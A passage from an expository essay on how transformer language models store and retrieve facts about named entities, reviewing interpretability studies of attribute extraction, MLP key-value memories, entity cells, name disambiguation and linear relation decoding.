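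Geva and colleagues found these examples by manual inspection and didn't count how common such neurons are. The words suggest topics that many subjects share, whereas an entity cell would respond to one entity. If most enrichment works this way, the information about Walters is in the combination of neurons that his name activates rather than in any single neuron.

### Extracting the attribute

To find where the model extracts the one attribute that the relation specifies, Geva and colleagues projected each attention output at the last position onto the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention sublayer produced such an event for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP sublayers. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%.

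Extraction by attention depended on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2, the extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it couldn't attend to the other tokens. The rate was 44.4% when the last position could attend only to the subject representation and itself, so these two vectors contain much of what the model needs, but apparently not all of it.

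Attention does not simply copy the answer from the top of the subject's list. At extraction events, the answer's average rank in the subject representation was 999.5, and attention moved it to first place. A few very low rankings could account for much of that average, but it suggests that the answer is often not among the 50 tokens that the attributes rate counts. The related tokens among those 50 show that enrichment has happened, but the answer may depend on parts of the vector that have little effect on the projection.

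Geva and colleagues then tested whether extraction needs enrichment. They took the subject's vectors from an early layer and gave them to the attention sublayers of all later layers, as if enrichment had stopped there. This lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same to the other tokens had a weaker effect, and most of the processing that mattered for those tokens happened in the first layer. The extraction rate was 0.05 with their starting vectors and 0.59 with their vectors from layer 1. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, the subject needs many more layers of processing than the words after it.

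### Facts stored in attention heads

Extraction could be a matter of reading out something that the MLP sublayers have put into the subject representation. Geva and colleagues found that some of the information is in the attention heads themselves. For each head they computed

G = E W_VO Eᵀ

Here E has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and W_VO is the matrix that the head applies to whatever it attends to. The row of G for "iPod" gives the score that the head would add to every other token if it attended to the plain vector for "iPod". In one head at layer 37 of GPT-2, "Apple" has one of the highest scores in that row.

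In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, a head involved had the answer among its top ten tokens for some token of the subject's name. GPT-2's mappings from name tokens to answers were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24–45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their weights contained hundreds of these mappings, including "Helsinki" to "Finnish" and "Dublin" to "Irish". The method is approximate because the heads receive enriched vectors in a real run, not plain token vectors. The count may therefore miss some mappings and include others that play no part in the answer.

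If this is right, a file on the iPod would be stored in at least two places. Early MLP sublayers supply some of its contents, and attention heads in much later layers supply others. The subject representation would then contain some of the information itself and act as a key to information still in the weights. It needn't contain "Apple" in any form, as long as it contains something that the right head turns into "Apple". This would help explain how an answer could rank around 1,000th in the vector and first after extraction.

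It also complicates the test for independence. If an experimenter erased every trace of "Apple" from the subject representation, the model might still answer "Apple" because a head supplies it. That wouldn't show that a record had survived a change to its contents, since the part supplied by the head was never in the vector. Conversely, patching the iPod's vector into another prompt might produce "Apple" there even though the vector carried only the key.

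Some of the mappings seem closer to guessing where someone is from by their name than to retrieving a file about them. For the theologian Philippus van Limborch, one head maps the token "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam". The answer was right, but the same mapping would apply to anyone with "van" in their name. Another head maps "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish".

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, work out in theory how far the location of the facts can vary. They consider N subjects, each with one attribute for each of R relations. In one design, each subject's vector is a row of R blocks, and each block encodes the answer for one relation. The MLP stores no facts. It only picks out the block that the relation asks for. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can do this with vectors of length

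d = 6R log N + 1

Going from a thousand subjects to a million only about doubles this length. Each subject still needs its own vector, so the total number of parameters isn't much smaller than in other designs, but nearly all the facts are in those vectors. In the alternative design, the vectors only identify the subjects, and an MLP with a width proportional to N × R looks up each subject-relation pair.

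They trained small transformers on artificial facts, and the models learned something like the first design. With the MLP frozen and suitable new subject vectors supplied, the model could answer questions about an entirely new set of facts without retraining. Such a vector closely resembles a file, with a separate place for each kind of information. GPT-2 seems to mix the two designs. Its subject representations carry a lot of information, but its heads also contain particular facts, which a general-purpose selector wouldn't need.

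### Tests on newer models

Later studies confirm that enrichment happens, though they disagree about some of the mechanism. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) added a control that the attributes rate lacks. They compared how strongly the MLP outputs at a subject's last token promote that subject's attributes with how strongly they promote another subject's. This controls for words that score highly for any subject. In all five models they tested, the MLP outputs promoted the subject's own attributes more strongly. The difference was smallest in GPT-2 XL, the model that supplied much of the evidence for the original account.

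Kukreja and colleagues also put irrelevant sentences before the question, as in "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". The enrichment of "Germany" stayed effectively the same, as one would expect if the model had a record of Germany that didn't depend on context. But the MLP sublayers also enriched irrelevant words like "Computers" with their own associations, and a model can connect computers with software without having a file on a particular individual. Models seem to enrich meaningful words in general, so enrichment at a person's name is weak evidence that the model has a file on that person.

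The MLP sublayers may not supply most of the subject's attributes in every model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing and a version of the attributes-rate experiment on 17 models. The GPT models and most of the Llama models behaved largely as expected. In models from the Qwen family, restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, and setting them to zero removed many of the subject's attributes. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models store much of their factual information in early attention sublayers.

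Another experiment by Choe and colleagues instead suggests that MLP layers matter more. They restored the subject's vector but kept either the most important MLP layers or the most important attention layers corrupted. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, this reduced the benefit of restoration by 84% for MLP layers and by only 8% for attention layers. Choe and colleagues think this test underestimates attention because information can get around a disabled attention layer. Another possible explanation for the conflicting results is that early attention combines the parts of a name. The last token of "Beats Music" can't lead to information about the company until it has received information from "Beats", so removing early attention would disrupt enrichment even if all the facts were in the MLP sublayers.

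Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how many layers a model needs to recall a single fact. For each of 2,000 prompts per model, they looked for the earliest layer at which they could stop updating the subject's vectors without losing the answer. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, the attributes rate keeps rising long after the same relative depth. The models are different, so the comparison is loose, but either much of the later enrichment is unnecessary for the answer or the early vectors contain the fact in a form that vocabulary projection doesn't detect.

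Hochman and colleagues then removed layers from the process by giving them a different subject's vectors. Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In about 80% of cases, a second set of layers, usually deeper, could also produce the same answer. The model may not normally use these backups, but they would allow self-repair after an ablation.

They also tested whether the finished subject representation is enough by itself. Replacing it with another subject's removed the original answer in more than 99% of cases. But when they kept the finished representation and replaced the subject's vectors in all the earlier layers, the model still failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. So later positions must sometimes read the subject's vectors before enrichment is complete. If the residual stream contains an active copy of a file, that copy can be spread over several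 layers, and patching only the last of them will miss part of it.

MLP sublayers are more involved in extraction than the original account suggested. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, found that in two multilingual GPT-style models, MLP sublayers at the last position extract the answer for most languages, often before any attention sublayer has. In English, attention still dominated. Information about the relation also didn't strictly arrive before information about the subject. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studied questions with several right answers, reports that attention brings information about the subject to the last position, where MLP sublayers use it to promote all the right answers. In such cases attention moves material for finding the answers, so even more of the "file" may be outside the subject representation.

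In an experiment that bears on convergence, Fierro and colleagues took the vector at the last position of an English prompt and put it into a prompt about a different subject in another language. The model applied the English prompt's relation to the new subject and answered in English. The extraction step therefore depends on the language, while the subject representation seems to work largely the same way across languages. We would expect this if a person's name in Russian and in Spanish led to the same record, but similar sets of associates in both languages could have the same effect.

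The subject representation can also change with the context. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The correct answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. When they moved the subject representation from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, the score for Real Madrid rose and the score for Juventus fell, while the scores for other years' answers hardly changed. Adding a general "2010" component, which they estimated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of the effect.

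By the last token of Ronaldo's name, the vector already favours the club he played for in the year in the prompt, so the model doesn't simply retrieve one fixed record of his career and leave the choice of club to the end. The attention mask allows this only because the year comes before the name. Niwa and colleagues also found a second route, in which the last position reads the year directly and MLP sublayers in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one club. Both routes could still rely on a standing file in the weights, with the model loading different parts of it for different years. A test for persistence would then have to find the part of the vector that stays the same from year to year and show that the model uses it to retrieve facts about Ronaldo.

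## How a name is matched to stored information

To recall that Michael Jordan played basketball, a language model has to combine the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan", since neither is enough to identify him. There are many Michaels and many Jordans, and Jordan is also a country. On the usual account, attention heads in the first few layers copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Neurons in the MLP sublayers then respond to the combination, and their output weights add the associated information to the residual stream. Whether this is file retrieval depends on exactly what the neurons respond to.

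### Keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for treating an MLP sublayer as a memory. They call a neuron's input weights its key and its output weights its value.

They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. Graduate students looked at the 25 pieces of text that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys, and found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

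Any number of neurons in an MLP sublayer can activate at once because they don't compete, so the sublayer is not a "memory" in the sense of a catalogue that returns one card for one call number. In this model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked token in the layer's output was not the top-ranked token for any single value. So even if some neuron held a record of Michael Jordan, the sublayer would normally return it mixed with hundreds of other values.

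Single neurons may not be the right thing to examine, and many researchers prefer the features of sparse autoencoders. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the two on a standard set of benchmarks and found only small differences. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that identified properties of a text from a layer's activations scored 0.85 with autoencoder features and 0.83 with plain neurons. But they still scored 0.80 with a randomly initialised transformer, so finding a neuron that matches a recognisable property is, by itself, weak evidence of what a model has learned.

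### Merging the parts of a name

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the most detailed account of how a model merges tokens, though they studied words, not names. They took words that Llama-2-7B normally treats as one token and split them in two, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". They then measured the cosine similarity between the late-layer vector at the last fragment and the vector for the intact word. It was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error".

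Since both words end in the same fragment, the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first fragment. Busigin and Pinter took the output of an early attention sublayer (layer 1, counting from 0) from a successful run on a word like "poor" and patched it into a failed run on a word like "error". On average this moved the result 53% of the way towards that of the successful run. They also tested pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food". For these pairs, patching the attention output had almost no effect (1%), while patching the MLP output of the same layer again moved the result 53% of the way. Attention therefore supplies the earlier fragment, and the MLP sublayer combines it with the last one. The same pattern appeared in all twelve models they studied, although in some it took up to ten layers.

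Busigin and Pinter also argue that the MLP sublayer does not look up a discrete entry. When they scaled its output from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because adding half of a single stored vector would probably have had a partial effect too. A more informative test would be to change the input gradually from one word to another and see whether the output switches at some point.

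Names seem to go through the same process. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) used probes trained to recover the earlier tokens of an expression from the vector at its last token. It reports that this information fades in the early layers, both for words like "northeastern" and for entities like the Eiffel Tower. The model seems to replace the separate tokens with a representation of the whole expression.

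Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to recover the full name from that last vector. They gave the model only that vector and a trained input vector that prompts it to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, compared with 9% for random sequences of three tokens. The frequency of a name in the training data mattered more than its length. Models therefore treat familiar names differently from arbitrary strings, but the vector often doesn't preserve the exact name. This is compatible with file retrieval, because a model no longer needs the exact name once it has used it to find the stored information.

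### An attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how individual neurons get from an athlete's name to a sport. They tested the language model Pythia 2.8B on 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, using prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

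The Google DeepMind team first removed as much of the model as they could. For two-token names, they replaced the first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. The five MLP sublayers in layers 2–6 did the lookup, and the team then read the sport with a fixed linear formula derived mainly from the weights of one attention head. This simplified model still gave the right sport for about 86% of athletes. The team could read the sport about as well after removing all the text before the name, so the model looks it up even when nothing in the prompt is about sport.

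The hard part is that a sum of two names is misleading. Suppose a "basketball neuron" gives a score a to each first name and a score b to each surname, and responds when the total exceeds a threshold t. If it responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

a(Michael) + b(Jordan) > t and a(Tim) + b(Duncan) > t

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping gives

[a(Michael) + b(Duncan)] + [a(Tim) + b(Jordan)] > 2t

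At least one of the totals in brackets must be greater than t, so the neuron will also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, whether or not they play basketball. To avoid this, the model has to do more at some point than add up separate contributions from the first and last names.

A model could simply have neurons that each detect a whole name and write everything the model has learned about that person. This is the neuron-level version of a file. If the model worked this way, the same neurons would matter for every fact about a person. To test this, the team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The effects were moderately correlated only for the years of his NBA draft (1984) and an Olympic appearance (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

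The team also measured how far a neuron responds to the combination of two names. If A means that the first name is Michael and B means that the surname is Jordan, the non-linear excess is

E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

where E is the neuron's average response. The excess is 1 for a neuron that responds with 1 to the full name and 0 to everything else, and it is 0 for a neuron that just adds up the two names. The neurons that fed most directly into the answer did show an excess, but most of it was already in their input. In the median case a neuron's own activation function accounted for only 23%. Earlier layers had done much of the work of combining the names.

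This suggested a second hypothesis, called hash and lookup. A hash function turns each input into a code that looks random, so even similar inputs get unrelated codes. The first MLP sublayers might give Michael Jordan a code unrelated to Michael Smith's, and later ones might use that code to look up facts. This would be almost ideal file retrieval, because the code would serve only as an address and contain no information about Jordan.

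The strong form of the hash and lookup hypothesis was also false. If the early layers only computed a hash, a probe should not be able to read the sport from them, but probe accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The MLP sublayers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. However, they did break up the additive structure of the names, by about 60–70% on the team's measure. The team thinks hash and lookup may be partly true but admits that the weaker version is very hard to falsify. They thought they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal.

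They did find one fairly clear neuron, in layer 5, that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Ablating it increased the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responds to "goal" in "football goalkeeping" and to "External" in "External Links", and even the baseball it responds to is shared by hundreds of athletes. The Michael Jordan result covers only one man in one model, but it is evidence against the idea that his name activates a neuron that holds his whole record. If Pythia has a file on him, it is probably spread across several places in the weights that his name leads to, and its contents come together only in the residual stream.

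### Combining features and recalling them

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes these steps more generally as feature combination and feature recall. In feature combination, a network detects something complex by combining simpler features, as when an image classifier detects a circle from pieces of its edge. In feature recall, an active feature triggers information stored in the weights. In Beckmann's idealised version of the Jordan example, a neuron's input weights combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for Michael Jordan, and its output weights recall that he plays basketball and played for the Chicago Bulls. The recalled information can be false, because it depends only on the associations the model formed in training.

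The trouble is that the same matrix multiplication can always be read in both ways. Let x be a vector of input features and W a matrix of weights, where wᵢₖ connects input i to output k. The value of output k is

yₖ = Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢₖ

This looks like combination, because many inputs contribute to one output. But one can also compute all the outputs together, by taking each row of W, multiplying it by its input and adding up the results:

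y = Σᵢ xᵢ (row i of W)

This looks like recall because each input retrieves a stored row. The kth entry of row i is wᵢₖ, so the kth entry of the second sum is Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢₖ, the same as in the first. We therefore can't tell from the arithmetic which description is right.

Beckmann accepts that the difference may be only a matter of interpretation, but also proposes a way to measure it. The connectivity ratio of output k is the size of its largest incoming weight divided by the total size of all its incoming weights:

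CRₖ = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

For weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.9 / 1 = 0.9, which suggests recall because one input dominates. For four weights of 0.25, the ratio is 0.25 / 1 = 0.25, the lowest possible with four inputs, which suggests combination. Beckmann notes that the inputs and outputs should be features rather than raw neurons, since a neuron often helps represent several features.

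Computed from the weights alone, the ratio would misclassify the most obvious cases of factual recall. Suppose a model has features for 500 basketball players, each connected to "plays basketball" with the same weight. The ratio for "plays basketball" is then 1/500 = 0.002, so the case would be classified as combination, even though Michael Jordan's feature can activate "plays basketball" alone. Beckmann mentions in a footnote that one could multiply the weights by the actual activations. This solves the problem because when only Jordan's feature is active, it supplies the entire input and the ratio is 1. The correction can also lower the ratio. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and activations of 0, 1 and 1, the largest weight contributes nothing and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

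Even a perfect version of the ratio wouldn't distinguish file retrieval from description matching. A model could combine "emperor", "French" and "Waterloo" into a Napoleon feature and then recall his birthplace from that feature alone, which would look the same as if it had started from his name. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the model combined parts of a name or properties of a person.

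### Is matching a name a kind of description matching?

The distinction between file retrieval and description matching is useful only if a description must include properties of the man, such as his sport and his team, and not just properties of the text that mentions him. Every neuron compares its input with a pattern, so if properties of the text were enough, a neuron that responds to "Michael Jordan" would be matching a description. So would a clerk who looks for a folder marked "Jordan, M.", and nothing would count as file retrieval.

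By this standard, the first steps of the lookup are mostly not description matching. The vector at "Jordan" starts with little more than information about two tokens. Names carry some descriptive information, since a model can often guess from a name where someone comes from, but not enough to distinguish Michael Jordan from thousands of other Americans.

In later layers the difference becomes less clear, because neurons can respond to attributes that earlier neurons added as well as to the name. The baseball neuron does this to some extent, as the direction it detects partly overlaps with the directions that promote "baseball". When the Google DeepMind team removed the information in those directions from the neuron's input, its score for separating baseball players from other athletes fell from about 89% to 83%, where 50% is chance. So most of its ability to pick out baseball players didn't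 depend on the model having already marked them as baseball players, though it may have used related information that the team didn't remove.

A descriptivist could object that "the bearer of the name 'Michael Jordan'" is itself a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Names* discusses a theory on which "Alice" means something like "named 'Alice'". The standard reply is that this theory may be circular. If being named "Alice" just means being one of the people "Alice" applies to, then being named "Alice" can't explain why the name applies to them.

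This reply doesn't apply to how a model finds information, because a system can compare a string with a label without working out whom the label applies to. As with Karin Holt, a name that always leads to its own record works as a label, whether or not one calls it a description.

Descriptions are useful when two people have the same name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zera Yacob, the name of a seventeenth-century Ethiopian philosopher and a fifteenth-century emperor of Ethiopia. Someone who knows of both probably connects a short description with each and uses it to decide which one a speaker means. The description doesn't have to be specific enough to determine what the name refers to. "The Roman author" is enough to distinguish Marcus Tullius Cicero from the town of Cicero in Illinois, even though it also describes his brother Quintus. A model with two files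 under the same name would need a similar way to choose between them.

### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for something like a labelled file. They looked for a language-model counterpart to the "grandmother cell" of the title, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The counterpart, which they called an entity cell, is a single MLP neuron that responds consistently to one entity across prompts.

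They used 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities, and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron in the model. They standardised each activation by subtracting the neuron's mean over 399 unrelated prompts and dividing by its standard deviation over the same prompts. If z is the standardised activation, the neuron's stability score for an entity is

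S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about that entity, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

The score is highest for neurons that respond strongly and steadily. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron can score highly just because its two activations happen to be close. If its standardised activations are 3.00 and 3.02, the score is about 3.01² / 0.01 = 906. A neuron with activations of 10 and 12 responds far more strongly but scores only 11² / 1 = 121. The score also doesn't take into account responses to other entities, so a neuron that responded to every American president could be identified as Obama's cell. The evidence that a cell belongs to one entity has to come from the later experiments.

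In Qwen2.5-7B, the top cells for 99% of the entities were in layers 0–5 of 28. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", both ordinary English words. Nothing in the method favours early layers, and one would expect a model to merge the parts of a name in roughly these layers.

Yona and colleagues then tested whether the cells matter for recall. They multiplied a cell's activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. With Barack Obama's cell at −3, the model's score on facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score on Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 had a substantial effect on their own entity without disrupting the model in general. This test is harsher than ordinary ablation, which only removes a cell's contribution. A factor of −3 also adds three times the opposite of that contribution, so it might block recall of facts about Obama even if the model could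 recall them without the cell.

The injection experiment is more impressive. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the vector at X to an average over many entities and then activated one entity's cell. They tested only cells that had passed the ablation check, using the 109 questions that the model could answer when given the actual name. The first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of these questions, compared with 1.8% when they used the average vector alone or activated another entity's cell.

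A neuron can only add its one value vector, scaled up or down. For about half of the 79 entities in this experiment, that vector was enough to make the model answer about the right entity when the prompt contained neither the name nor a description. Activating the top five neurons worked for only one more entity. However, Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity from a range of up to 200 times the normal deviation from the average, and they acknowledge that this makes the result optimistic. The result shows that these neurons can select a record when activated strongly enough, but they may do less in an ordinary run.

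The cells also seem to do more than detect particular tokens. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" shared a top cell. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared one, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. Of the 200 entities, 190 kept the same top cell after further training turned the model into an assistant.

In models from other companies, the results are much weaker:

| Model | Cells that passed the ablation check (of 200) | Of these, entities that passed injection | Same cell for variant names |
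|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 | no comparable figure |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |

Even Qwen3-8B, from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave more mixed results. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data could explain why the effect is so clear in Qwen2.5. Alternatively, the other models may also have entity records but spread each one over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss. Either way, the evidence for entity cells comes mostly from one model.

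### Entities or last words

Yona and colleagues list the top neuron for each of the 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B. The list is a hard test of their interpretation. Japan and the Empire of Japan share neuron 7726 in layer 1. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share neuron 10473 in layer 2, and Troy and Helen of Troy share neuron 17460 in the same layer. In each pair, the shorter name is the last word of the longer one.

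The shared cells look more like detectors for the words "Madrid" and "Troy" than for particular entities. A city and a football club are different things, as are a city and a queen, so each should have its own cells if cells followed entities. Japan is weaker evidence, because the Empire of Japan was the same country at an earlier time and a model might well keep one file for both.

The Madrid cell passed the ablation check for both the city and the club, so passing the check is weak evidence that a cell represents a particular entity. The city and the club share many facts, such as being in Spain. A cell for the word "Madrid" could therefore affect answers about both without being a record of either.

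Mexico and New Mexico have different cells (neuron 977 in layer 1 and neuron 10866 in layer 4), so the last word can't be the whole explanation. A model may develop a separate cell when the last word would be badly misleading, as "Mexico" would be for a state in a different country, though "Madrid" is also misleading for a football club. The difference might just as well come from how often each name appears in the training data. Only four pairs in the list have this form, and the other three each share a cell.

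The results for aliases don't establish whether cells stand for entities or for words. A cell for the word "Paris" could respond to the same word in Russian or Chinese script and still respond to "Paris" in "Treaty of Paris". The FBI example is harder to explain this way, because the acronym and the full name share no words. Some cells may therefore stand for entities and others for words that a model has learned to recognise across languages.

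Will Smith has a cell that passed the ablation check, but it may simply be a cell for "Smith". The Google DeepMind team's non-linear excess would help to distinguish these two possibilities. If the cell responds with 1 to anyone called Smith and with 0 to everyone else, its excess for "Will" and "Smith" is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. If it responds with 1 only to Will Smith, the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The wrong-cell control in the injection experiment can't distinguish them, because a cell for someone with a different surname would fail either way. A better control would be to inject the Will Smith cell and check whether it brings up facts about Adam Smith.

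### Names with several bearers

Georgia is a country and an American state, and Jordan is a country and a common surname. Each name has one cell in the list. Georgia's passed the ablation check, but Jordan's failed. Georgia's single cell doesn't show that the model has only one record for both Georgias, because the method picks one top neuron for each name and a prompt like "The history of Georgia" doesn't indicate which Georgia is meant. A model with two separate files would also get one cell.

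If the Georgia cell is the label on a file, though, the label can't be unique to one place. Either it leads to a mixture of facts about the state and the country, or something else has to choose between two files. One could test this by suppressing the cell and asking about Atlanta and Tbilisi in prompts that make clear which Georgia is meant.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, studied how models separate such cases. They collected sentences that mention known entities and checked whether the vectors for each entity's mentions form their own cluster. Their score combines the proportion of vectors in an entity's cluster that belong to that entity with the proportion of the entity's mentions that fall in the cluster. Perfect separation scores 1.

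In five models, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, the overall scores were about 0.8–0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66–0.8 when one entity had several names. In Llama-2-7B, the two Georgias were mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separate by layer 8. Their name is the same, so the surrounding text must have separated them. Words like "Atlanta" or "Caucasus" presumably help the model tell the Georgias apart, just as "the philosopher" and "the emperor" help someone who knows of both Zera Yacobs.

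This is a limited form of description matching, because the name narrows the choice to a few records and the context selects one of them. This selection may come after the first step of the lookup. The Georgia cell in Qwen2.5 is in layer 1, whereas the separation in Llama-2 develops over the following layers. These are different models, so the order is only a guess, but it would make sense for a model to start with the things a word could refer to and then select one of them.

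The method probably makes the clusters look tidier than they are in normal use. Sakata and colleagues had the models read each sentence twice and took the vector from the second reading, so it could include information from words after the name. They also reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions with a technique that finds directions in which the labelled entities differ. And sentences about the state of Georgia might cluster because they are all about American politics, whether or not the model has a record of the state.

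Different names for one entity don't always retrieve the same information. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, the score in Llama-2-7B was only 0.5. Sakata and colleagues also asked that model where organisations had their headquarters and when they were founded, using different names for each organisation. When the names were similar, an average of 71% of the answers matched the most common answer, but this fell to 39% when the names were very different. If the model has a single file on each of these organisations, some of the names fail to retrieve it.

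Qwen2.5-7B partly passes the selection test for well-known entities. Activating one neuron that normally responds to a name can produce the right answers even when the rest of the vector is an average, so the model doesn't need a description of the entity. For some entities, the neuron seems to correspond to a word that several things share, and when a name is ambiguous, the model has to use context to select the right one. The results for Llama and Mistral are too weak to count as a pass.

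None of these experiments tests the decisive case, in which the name matches one record and the properties match another. Vienna and Prague both have cells that passed the ablation check, so an experimenter could activate Vienna's cell in a vector that otherwise carries Prague's attributes and ask the model which country the city is in. If the model answered "Austria" with the cell at an ordinary level of activation, it would pass the selection test properly.

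## How one attribute is selected

Once a model has found its information about the Colosseum, it still has to select the attribute needed to complete the prompt. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the answer must be "Italy", although "Rome" is at least as closely connected with the building. If the model has something like a file on the Colosseum, the relation "is in the country of" might direct it to the field for country. But there may be no fields, and the name could instead make everything associated with the Colosseum more likely while the relation makes every country more likely. "Italy" could then win because it has support from both, which seems more like matching a description because the answer is what fits several constraints at once.

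### Reading a field with a linear map

The best-known evidence for fields comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They asked whether one simple formula per relation could replace everything a model does between the subject representation and the answer:

attribute ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here s is the subject representation at some intermediate layer, and the matrix W_r and the vector b_r depend only on the relation r. The formula's output approximates the final vector at the last position. If the formula works for "plays the instrument", the same W_r and b_r turn the vector for Miles Davis into "trumpet" and the vector for Carol Jantsch into "tuba". Applying the formula would then amount to reading the same field in each musician's record.

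Hernandez and colleagues derived the formula from the model's own computation. Let F(s) be the final vector that the model computes from s when the prompt expresses the relation. Near a particular subject s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = J s + [F(s₀) − J s₀]

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each entry of the output changes with each entry of s. Averaging J over eight example subjects gives W_r, and averaging the bracket gives b_r. The raw estimate understated how much the output changes, so they also multiplied W_r by a constant.

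They tested 47 relations, mainly on GPT-J and only with facts the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's top answer for most subjects. It did much worse with the vectors the model looks up before any enrichment. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched more than 6% of its answers. Most of the relations with the worst results have names of people or companies as answers, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for a model to encode linearly at one layer.

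To check that the model uses this information, Hernandez and colleagues ran the formula backwards. If o is the output for Miles Davis and o′ is the output for Cat Stevens, who plays the guitar, the change to make in Davis's vector is

Δs = W_r⁻¹(o′ − o)

The edits used an approximate inverse of W_r that ignores its weakest directions. For almost all relations, they produced the intended answer more often than the formula predicted the model's ordinary answers. The formula can also find an attribute that the model doesn't output. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked for the capital, GPT-J repeated the falsehood. Across 11,891 prompts of this kind, the model's top answer was right 2% of the time, but the formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, was right 54% of the time.

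How well the formula works depends on more than the relation. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) called the Jacobian estimate crude and trained a linear probe to match the model's output probabilities instead. They studied properties of whole sentences, such as tense. The probe reproduced Llama 3.1's probabilities almost exactly for tense but was less accurate for the smaller Gemma 2, and rewording a question had varied effects. Llama was poor at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and the probe could approximately recover its wrong answers too. A linear readout therefore reflects the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is true.

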